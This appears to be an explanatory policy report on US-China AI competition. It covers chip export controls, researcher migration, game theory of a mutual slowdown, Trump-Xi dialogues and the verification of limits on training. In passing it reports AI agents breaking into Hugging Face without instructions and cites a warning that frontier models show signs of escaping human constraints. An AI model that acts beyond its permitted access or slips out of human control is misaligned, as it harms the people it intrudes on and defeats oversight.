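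Alexander doubts that a shortage of chips leads Chinese researchers to more efficient methods. He argues that researchers in both countries already work as hard as they can on using less compute, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones. Even if scarcity did produce better methods, American companies could use many of them on far more chips, because DeepSeek publishes many of its own.

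The controls have limited China's compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The controls' effect on the best Chinese models is less certain, because a chip shortage hampers a single training run much less than a whole industry, and Chinese companies had stockpiled American chips before the rules tightened. That effect should increase as training runs grow.

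### Whether either pair of views is consistent

Alexander says that people who oppose safety rules because of competition with China, but support selling it chips, are ignoring the larger threat to the American lead. By his conversion of compute into time, a fall in the US compute advantage from 11.7 times to 2.4 times would shorten that lead by about eight to 17 months, compared with less than a week for the safety rules he examined. This overstates the immediate loss, because the projections count only chips added in one year and each country also has older ones. But even if the true figure were a tenth as large, chip sales would shorten the lead far more than the rules would.

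He also asks people who say that scarcity makes China stronger whether the United States should pass safety rules a hundred times stricter than the current proposals, since these would also force American companies to manage with fewer chips. He says they then stop believing that scarcity helps.

The best defence of Huang and Sacks is that they are thinking of a different contest. If winning means that most of the world builds on American technology, it is a mistake to adopt safety rules that delay American companies' products or export controls that lose them customers. Their view is also stronger if the contest is long, because the benefits of keeping Huawei small would build up over a decade, while the harm from selling China some older chips comes mostly in the next few years. But they can't consistently add Sacks's claim that every month counts unless they can show that H200s would not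 save Chinese developers several months.

Safety advocates who support controls face the opposite question of why they want to slow American developers at all if a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. Amodei thinks the two policies fit together because controls give American developers extra time, which he wants them to spend on safety. His position also depends on powerful AI coming soon. If it were 15 years away, China might have its own machines by then, and the controls would have cost American companies a large market for little benefit.

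The combination is harder to defend for people who think the race itself is the danger. Controls may deepen the hostility that makes developers careless, and they hinder talks with Beijing. These people can still support the controls to limit the spread of dangerous AI, or because any treaty that limits training would have to track chips. Alexander points out that location tags on chips would help verify an international pause and make smuggling much harder.

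AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise between banning chip sales and allowing them freely. The US would sell only chips that match the best ones China can mass-produce, and would limit the number according to how much compute each country has. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei, but China would not benefit automatically from each American advance. The H200 would not currently qualify, because it has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C. Beijing might also refuse the chips, as it refused the H20.

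### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most basic unknown is how much compute China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that American officials can't tell how Chinese companies use and misuse compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers. BIS could also publish chip deliveries alongside export approvals. Epoch AI has begun to estimate chip imports from customs data, according to its *Geopolitics of AI* page, but those data won't accurately count smuggled chips.

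If Beijing lets in many H200s, researchers can measure s directly by tracking Huawei's unfilled orders. If Huawei still sells everything it makes, the H200s are adding to China's compute, and the argument that they leave less room for Huawei fails. If Chinese companies cancel Ascend orders and Huawei cuts production, Huang was right about the market, and the remaining question is whether weakening Huawei is worth putting more American chips in Chinese hands.

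Engineers can test Huawei's progress by taking its chips apart. By late 2025, every Ascend chip that outsiders were known to have opened contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, stockpiled before the export controls tightened. The controls are becoming less effective if new Ascends contain Chinese parts and Huawei ships millions of them, but they are working if output falls as the stockpile of foreign parts runs out.

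The controls' effect on Chinese models will take longer to see. Supporters expect those models to fall further behind as training needs more compute. If the compute gap keeps widening through 2027 and private tests still show the best Chinese models only six months behind, the controls will have done much less for the American lead than Amodei and Chhabra expect. Researchers would need to allow for distillation, which could hide part of the controls' effect.

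## Where AI researchers come from and where they go

A country can also slow its own AI development by losing researchers. People who have trained frontier models know which methods failed and why, and they take that knowledge to their next employer. Late in 2025 Jensen Huang asked himself whether the United States could fall behind China and answered "absolutely yes". The Economist reported that he worried more about people than chips, and quoted him as saying that "winning developers is everything".

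Critics of safety rules and critics of the Trump administration's immigration policy both say the policies they oppose drive researchers away. Rohit Krishnan suspects that compliance work puts off the most talented recruits. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, warns that visa restrictions on Chinese students could speed up China's training of its own researchers and reduce American influence.

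### Counting conference authors

Most of the evidence comes from one conference, NeurIPS, which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. The think tank MacroPolo randomly sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022 and looked up where each had studied and worked. It treated the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. In MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the share of authors from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022.

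MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment took over the project. For Carnegie's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference, about 40 percent of the total.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
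| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |

The share of NeurIPS authors based in the United States fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 34 percent in 2025, but their number more than doubled because the conference grew from 1,428 accepted papers to 5,823. The number of authors based in China grew about fifteenfold.

The percentages are approximate. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percent for the 2022 sample, which had only 867 authors. The Economist traced almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference and found that 51 percent had started in China, six percentage points below Carnegie's figure. It also found that 37 percent were at Chinese organisations and 32 percent at American ones.

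NeurIPS data probably also make China look stronger at the frontier than it is. The Economist points out that Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work for secretive companies that publish little. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that many moved to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences was a stronger predictor of moving to one of those firms than of moving to a university. A researcher can therefore appear in the NeurIPS data as a student and disappear from it after joining OpenAI.

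Staff lists avoid this problem, but each covers only one company. The Economist examined 483 people who contributed to GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution. Half of the first researchers at Meta's superintelligence laboratory were described as Chinese in a leaked list.

### Who stays in the United States

Most Chinese researchers who reach the United States have stayed. A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that nine in ten of those who completed AI doctorates in the country through 2018 remained for at least five years.

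Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, checked whether this had changed. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 people with Chinese first degrees who were studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three elsewhere. With a sample that small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent. The study covers only people who had arrived by 2019, so it can't show whether later graduates behave the same way.

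A head count doesn't measure how much one person can matter. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. China would still have Moonshot if the other nine had stayed in the United States, which would have raised the retention rate to 96 percent.

The United States has had more trouble attracting new researchers. Carnegie found that 69 percent of Chinese-origin authors worked in China in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2022. The Economist found that among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned home rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025.

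Even so, Carnegie calculates that the United States gained a net 2,145 researchers in its 2025 sample, while China lost a net 1,729. It also reports that 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio is based on researchers' origins, so a Chinese researcher who leaves California for Beijing does not count as American. Some news reports have mistaken it for a ratio of people moving in each direction.

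### DeepSeek's authors

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the careers of the 223 people credited on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had belonged only to Chinese institutions, and 49 had spent time at an American one, most of them for a single year.

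In June 2026, the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5 percent had spent their whole careers in China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China, which the institution presents as a US failure to retain researchers.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because people who contribute to DeepSeek's papers are very likely to be in China already. A Chinese graduate of Stanford who stayed in California to work for Google would not be in the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang's design measures retention much better, since they chose people who were in the United States and then waited to see who left.

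The data also contain some implausible careers, probably because OpenAlex merged different people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston list DeepSeek authors with current positions at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, and they include DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. Not everyone credited is a researcher, either. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 197 authors, including 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance.

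The finding about careers spent entirely in China is more reliable. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. The United States therefore had no chance to retain them as graduates, though it might have attracted some of them as students.

### American visas and security checks

Starting in 2018, Chinese students faced long visa delays and talk of an outright ban. In 2020 Trump suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. Federal prosecutors brought cases against Chinese researchers, and many of the cases collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked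 it to document its researchers' ties to China.

The government has security reasons for some of this, because a researcher with access to model weights or training methods could pass them to a foreign company. But screening by nationality also deters people who have done nothing wrong, and nobody has published an estimate of how many secrets it has protected.

In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. It has been in and out of court ever since:

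- **June 2026.** A federal judge in a case brought by 20 states struck the fee down (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). The judge considered it an illegal tax.
- **July 2026.** An appeals court refused to revive it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026).
- **August 2026.** The administration proposed a $103,265 fee by regulation, in the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), to help pay for the immigration system.
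- **September 2026.** Trump renewed the original fee despite the ruling, as Anderson (2026), in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, describes.
- **October 2026.** A second federal judge blocked it, Ramesh (2026), in *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, reports.

The proposed regulation could affect AI more than the original fee. *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (Accounting Today, 2026) explains that the original fee applied to workers hired outside the United States, which spared most foreigners finishing doctorates at American universities. *U.S. proposes $103,265 fee for new H-1B cap-subject petitions* (Mullick, 2026) notes that the new fee could raise the cost of hiring those graduates too. The new fee would cover visas under the annual cap of 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Universities are exempt from the cap.

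A frontier company can afford the visa fee. If it pays a researcher $400,000 a year and the visa lasts three years, the fee adds about 9 percent to the salary bill. For a start-up that pays $150,000, it would add 23 percent.

### China's recruitment and travel limits

China tries to bring its own researchers home and to attract foreign ones. The Qiming Plan, its main scheme for senior scientists, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. In October 2025 the government introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers come without a job offer.

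China has had little success so far in recruiting foreign AI researchers, according to Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). More Chinese researchers are returning, but the Qiming Plan may not be the reason, since its salaries are far below what American AI companies pay. Researchers who had moved back told The Economist they were drawn by a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families. Chinese companies also recruit abroad. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes them courting researchers at NeurIPS and gives the example of Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent.

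China has discouraged some leading AI researchers from visiting the United States, fearing that they would give away secrets or be arrested. No study has measured the effect. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a Singapore scholar, Li, who expects famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders but students and mid-career engineers to do so less. Li said this would stop the spread of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together. Travel limits therefore hurt China too, because its companies still have more to learn from American companies than American companies have to learn from them.

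It is hard to say how much any of these policies matters. Carnegie attributes China's better retention to both its booming AI industry and American visa restrictions, but does not say how much each contributed. MacroPolo's figures suggest that American policy towards China can't be the whole explanation. Between 2019 and 2022, Indian researchers also became more likely to stay in India, and the share of all top researchers working abroad fell by 13 percentage points. The pandemic and growing AI industries outside the United States probably explain part of this shift.

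### Whether safety rules repel researchers

The US share of NeurIPS authors fell from 46 to 34 percent between 2022 and 2025. This decline is hard to attribute to safety rules, because California's SB 53, the first of the state laws on frontier AI, took effect only in January 2026. The $100,000 visa fee also came too late to explain much of it.

Rules could still repel researchers in the future. Krishnan argues in Strange Loop Canon that the burden of compliance builds up partly through "talent selection": a company with more procedures gradually attracts a different sort of employee. This is plausible, since many people have left large companies because they were tired of asking for permission, but he offers no data on AI researchers.

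A reader of Krishnan's article described the opposite pattern. The reader is friends with many strong AI researchers, who generally want to build very capable AI, but with some care. Many had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or universities, including some who had never taken an interest in AI safety. Amodei likewise writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many came because of a particular responsible practice.

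Neither account is strong evidence. The reader's friends may be unusual, and new employees have an obvious reason to tell their chief executive that they admire the company's principles. People also had other reasons to join Anthropic, including high pay, excellent models to work on and, until November, shares in a company about to go public. Counting moves between OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't show why people moved, since a fast-growing company will hire more people from its rivals whatever they think of its safety policy.

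The July petition by AI company employees is somewhat better evidence, because people who asked for a way to slow their own work are unlikely to resign over writing a risk assessment. It is not evidence of what the employees who declined to sign would do. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that too little caution can also drive people away.

Amodei's argument is also about competition between companies, not countries. When a researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, the number of researchers in the United States stays the same. If the law requires every large developer to take the same precautions, none of them gains a recruiting advantage from them. A researcher who hates compliance can stay in the United States by joining a start-up below the $500 million revenue threshold. Moving to China to escape regulation would make little sense, since China regulates its AI companies too.

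Researchers could test Krishnan's claim with career records like those Miserocchi and colleagues used. They would compare departures from companies just above the revenue threshold with departures from similar companies just below it, before and after January 2026. If safety rules drive people away, departures should rise only at the companies the law covers. The law covers few companies, so the study would detect a large rise in departures but could miss a small one.

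### Immigration and safety rules compared

Scott Alexander assumed that safety testing would cost a company $25 million a year. The proposed visa fee of $103,265 per person would cost a company about the same amount once it had hired 242 people.

A comparison in time needs more guesswork. If Chinese-origin authors had been as likely to work abroad in 2025 as in 2022, the share of all authors working outside China would have been larger by:

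0.57 × (0.69 − 0.57) ≈ 7 percent

If all of them had gone to the United States, it would have had about 41 percent of the authors instead of 34. It therefore has up to 17 percent fewer researchers than it might have had. The resulting delay depends on how much of the change American policy caused, and on how much AI progress depends on researchers as opposed to compute:

| Share of the change that US policy caused | If 1% fewer researchers slows progress by 0.1% | If 1% fewer researchers slows progress by 0.5% |
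|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2 days a year | 9 days a year |
| All of it | 6 days a year | 30 days a year |

Safety rules would delay development by about one to five weeks a year if they slowed it by 2 to 10 percent. The ranges overlap almost completely, so these figures can't show which policy harms the American lead more. The figures are also rough, because NeurIPS authors don't closely represent the staff of frontier companies, which can outbid other employers for the people they most want.

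Immigration restrictions that keep a researcher in Beijing instead of California hurt American companies and help Chinese ones, whereas a safety audit in California does not speed up DeepSeek. But limits on student visas take years to have an effect. A student whom the United States turns away in 2026 would probably not have finished a doctorate until about 2031. If AI is already doing most AI research by then, that student's absence will have made little difference to the competition with China, and the rules that matter most will be those that affect researchers who are already working.

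## Whether China would slow down too

If China slowed its AI development by as much as the United States did, safety rules would not shrink the American lead. David Sacks thinks China obviously would not. If he is right, the international framework that AI company employees requested in July would achieve little.

### Two versions of the choice

Suppose the US and China can each either race or slow down. The table shows both countries' scores for each outcome, with the American score first. Higher is better.

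| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country scores higher by racing, whether or not the other slows down. Racing gets the United States 5 instead of 4 if China slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same scores, so both countries race and get 1 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had slowed down.

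If a country that races alone might lose control of an AI built in a hurry, its payoff drops from 5 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. Each country now does best by doing whatever the other does. Let p be the chance that the other country slows down:

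value of slowing down = 4p

value of racing = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

If p is the probability that China slows down too, slowing down is better once p is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, racing is worth 1 + 4p and slowing down is worth only 4p, so racing is better however likely China is to slow down.

People who argue about China are often disagreeing about the payoff for racing alone. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" describes a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, would put that payoff far below 2. Amodei shares both fears. He wants to keep China behind, but the last of his three steps is an agreement with it.

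The two governments may also disagree about the situation they are in. If American leaders believe it is a prisoner's dilemma, they will race, and China's best response is to race too, even if its leaders would have preferred to stop. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist who signed the July petition, warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

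For the same reason, China's present behaviour reveals little about what it would do if the United States slowed down. In both tables, racing is the best response to a rival that is racing. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he had "no choice" but to join the arms race, which fits either table.

### What verification adds

Suppose both countries agree to slow down, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other country to start racing again. A cheat who gets away with it scores 5 in the prisoner's dilemma, and one who is caught scores 1:

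value of cheating = 5(1 − d) + d = 5 − 4d

Keeping the agreement is worth 4, so if a lone winner gets 5, cheating is the worse choice once the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. If a lone winner gets 20, that chance has to be above 84 percent. Someone who thinks the winner takes everything therefore needs much better inspections than someone who expects a modest advantage.

In the stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat if it trusts the other to slow down, so inspections only have to create that trust. They could be fairly crude, as long as each government continues to believe there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other is slowing down.

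### Content rules and catastrophe rules

China regulates AI more heavily than Sacks's remarks suggest, though mostly for reasons other than AI safety. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must keep its output consistent with "core socialist values". If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content with a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

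A 2024 technical standard describes how to carry out the assessment. It lists 31 risks, almost all of them about the content of a model's answers, including calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and leaked business secrets. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions.

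These rules can delay a product, as they delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot, but they don't limit training. The Interim Measures don't apply to a company that builds a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so it can train a model of any size and use it for its own research. The rules also don't reliably stop a model from helping criminals. DeepSeek is subject to them, but one of its models did badly on malicious requests in the US government's tests.

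Chinese officials have written about catastrophic risks from AI, but mostly in nonbinding documents. A national standards committee published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and updated it a year later. Both versions discuss humans losing control of AI and people using it to help develop biological and chemical weapons.

That may change. On 3 November 2026 the government's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. That ought to include training. But the State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and left it out in 2025, so the announcement is weak evidence that a law will follow.

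The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance, so the essay makes it harder to argue that Beijing considers the danger an American fantasy. However, the essay could also help Beijing gain more influence over international rules, and it did not commit China to any limits.

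The existing rules do show that Beijing will act against the commercial interests of its own technology companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin, and in 2025 they told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip. With that much power over a handful of AI developers, the government could quickly enforce a slowdown if it wanted one.

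### Superintelligence or applications

Whether China wants a slowdown depends on what it expects from AI. Its national plans concentrate on industry, and the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China could get much of the way to those targets with models no better than today's.

Beijing's treatment of American chips also suggests that it is focused on AI applications rather than a race to superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for Nvidia's H200 as they try to develop their own chips, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected a contest lasting decades might well put its own chip industry first, whereas one that expected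 superintelligence within two years would presumably want every good chip it could get.

The companies are more ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that artificial general intelligence was only a starting point and the eventual goal was superintelligence. Executives may exaggerate such goals to attract investors and recruits, though Kimi K3 suggests some of the ambition is real.

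One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expects Beijing to pursue both safety and speed. The contributor thinks China has an incentive to support shared practices on misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis, but also sees AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, as a chance to leap ahead. On this view, China will probably write rules for agents while hurrying to deploy them.

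If that is right, Beijing would find it easier to accept limits on training the most powerful models than limits on using AI in factories and offices. The United States would find the training limits harder to accept, because its advantage is greatest in the most powerful models. The form of a limit matters as much as its strictness. Beijing has reason to prefer that both countries stop at a fixed level of capability, since American developers would reach it first and Chinese developers would catch up about six months later, ending the American lead. If both countries halved their speed instead, which Washington has reason to prefer, China would need twelve months to cover the same gap.

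### How China received the slowdown calls

*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described the September 2026 proposals as an American containment strategy. Trump called them a conspiracy that benefited China. European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

Trump and Chinese state media made incompatible claims about who would gain from Amodei's plan, but each was reacting to a real part of it. Trump objected to slowing American companies, and Chinese commentators objected to keeping export controls in place during the slowdown. From Beijing, the offer looked like a joint slowdown in which China stays second. If Chinese leaders value that outcome at 1 instead of 4, it is no better for them than a race in which both sides score 1, and they have a chance of winning if they keep going. Salib's prediction that China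 will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently behind follows from the same reasoning.

The Chinese government was friendlier to talks than its newspapers were to Amodei. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards. On 28 September, two days after the US and China announced new talks, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing had endorsed them. But China gives up very little by supporting a dialogue, and the phrase "advancing AI" hardly suggests a wish to slow down.

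### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi and Trump met three times in 2026 before December. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that their May meeting in Beijing made the two countries' dealings on AI more practical. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete in AI but could cooperate even more. He said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The remark about guarding sounds as much like a complaint about export controls as an offer to cooperate on safety.

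The agreement came out the next night. In a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the administration announced two things:

- a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November
- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents"

China's State Council issued almost the same sentences, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both points. The statements differed mainly on what to call AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to refer to it as "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese statement still called it AI. Since the governments' accounts differ even on a name, they may also have trouble agreeing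 on what counts as a training run.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, the governments still had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

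A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents broke into Chinese banks without anyone's instructions, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could correct that. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). None of these working-level arrangements would delay a new model, but Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, saw them as an effort to make stability between the countries more durable.

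### Trump's refusal

Trump made clear that he did not want the talks to go much further. During Xi's visit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week after the visit, he turned down calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

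Bessent described a somewhat larger role for the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. That could be useful, since a test for dangerous hacking ability works equally well on American and Chinese models. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

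When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that Trump acknowledged AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, and that the Chinese account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

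The next day Bessent announced a further agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes beyond a November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a military agreement, so the agreement's exact terms are uncertain. In the same interview, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

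So far Washington has refused a joint slowdown more openly than Beijing has. But Xi can recommend restraint without giving anything up while Trump is certain to decline it, and Xi has not proposed a limit on training either.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit training is easier to verify than one to limit research, because large training runs need a lot of equipment in few places. The time a run takes is:

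days = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per chip per second × 86,400)

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. The data center would need around 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can find a data center that large and measure its heat, and it would be difficult to hide from the power company.

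Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, and that developers keep records proving which run each snapshot came from. Inspectors need not examine every chip. If a developer uses a fraction f of its chips for a forbidden run and inspectors examine n of them at random:

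chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a developer diverted 10 percent of its chips, inspectors would have a more than 99 percent chance of catching it by examining 50 chips. If it diverted 1 percent, they would have to examine about 300 for a 95 percent chance. Both figures assume that the snapshots are genuine and that inspectors know where all the chips are.

China might not slow down. Smugglers may have taken 140,000 chips there in 2024, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks if they were all as good as H100s and were in one place. Chips that have already disappeared are the hardest to count. Inspectors could count new ones more easily by registering every chip that leaves the few factories able to make them. For this to work, China would have to open Huawei's suppliers to foreign inspectors, and the United States and Taiwan would have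 to give similar access.

### What inspectors could miss

Better methods would gradually make any fixed limit on compute obsolete. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only an eighth as much compute after two years to reach the same performance, so the parties to an agreement would have to keep lowering the limit.

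Much of the recent progress also comes after the main training run, when developers improve a model with many smaller rounds of training. They can spread these rounds across several sites or mix them with answering customers' questions. Someone who steals or downloads a model doesn't need a training run. Inspectors could also do little about a researcher who thinks of a better method.

The speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei wants would be especially hard to check abroad, because a model writing AI research code uses the same chips in much the same way as a model writing code for an online shop. Evaluators embedded in a company could tell the difference by reading its internal records. But it is hard to imagine China giving foreigners such access to DeepSeek when it discourages DeepSeek's researchers from travelling, or the Pentagon giving Chinese inspectors the same access to American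 companies.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons program. Nuclear agreements did better because each side could count the other's missile silos from space. AI falls between the two, because data centers are about as visible as silos, but the work inside them is hard to observe, like work in a laboratory. A country that cheated could also gain a permanent advantage before anyone had proof. If a forbidden training run takes 29 days and inspectors visit every three months, they will often arrive after the model is finished.

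### Signs that China was willing

Better evidence would come from steps that require Beijing to give something up. The AI legislation promised in November is an early test. If it covers training and internal use, and regulators then make Moonshot or DeepSeek delay a frontier model because of a risk unrelated to political content, that would show China is willing to slow its own companies. A law that covers only labels, children and forbidden topics would change little.

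Another test is whether China uses the hotline to report accidents in its own laboratories, which would mean giving a rival embarrassing information for the sake of safety. If it reports nothing for years while outsiders keep discovering accidents, the hotline is probably for show. On verification, China could offer to register its large data centers and let inspectors sample their chips in return for the same access in the United States. Rejecting even a small trial at one site in each country would count against China, unless the American offer also required it to stay behind the United States.

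The most informative experiment would be a short American slowdown that China is invited to match. Every American frontier company could adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research, and Washington could promise to extend the wait only if Chinese companies adopted it too, under inspection. If China accepted, the two governments could try a longer wait. If it declined and its companies sped up, Sacks would have much better evidence than he has now, and the United States would have lost perhaps a few weeks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but neither has proposed such an experiment.

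## How the deceleration label has affected US policy

Officials who see a proposal as deceleration may refuse to discuss it or stop consulting its supporters. They may also expect those supporters to prove that AI is dangerous, without asking anyone to prove that it is safe. The word seldom appears in veto messages or executive orders, so its influence can only be inferred from which proposals officials considered, whom they listened to and whom they asked for proof.

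### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

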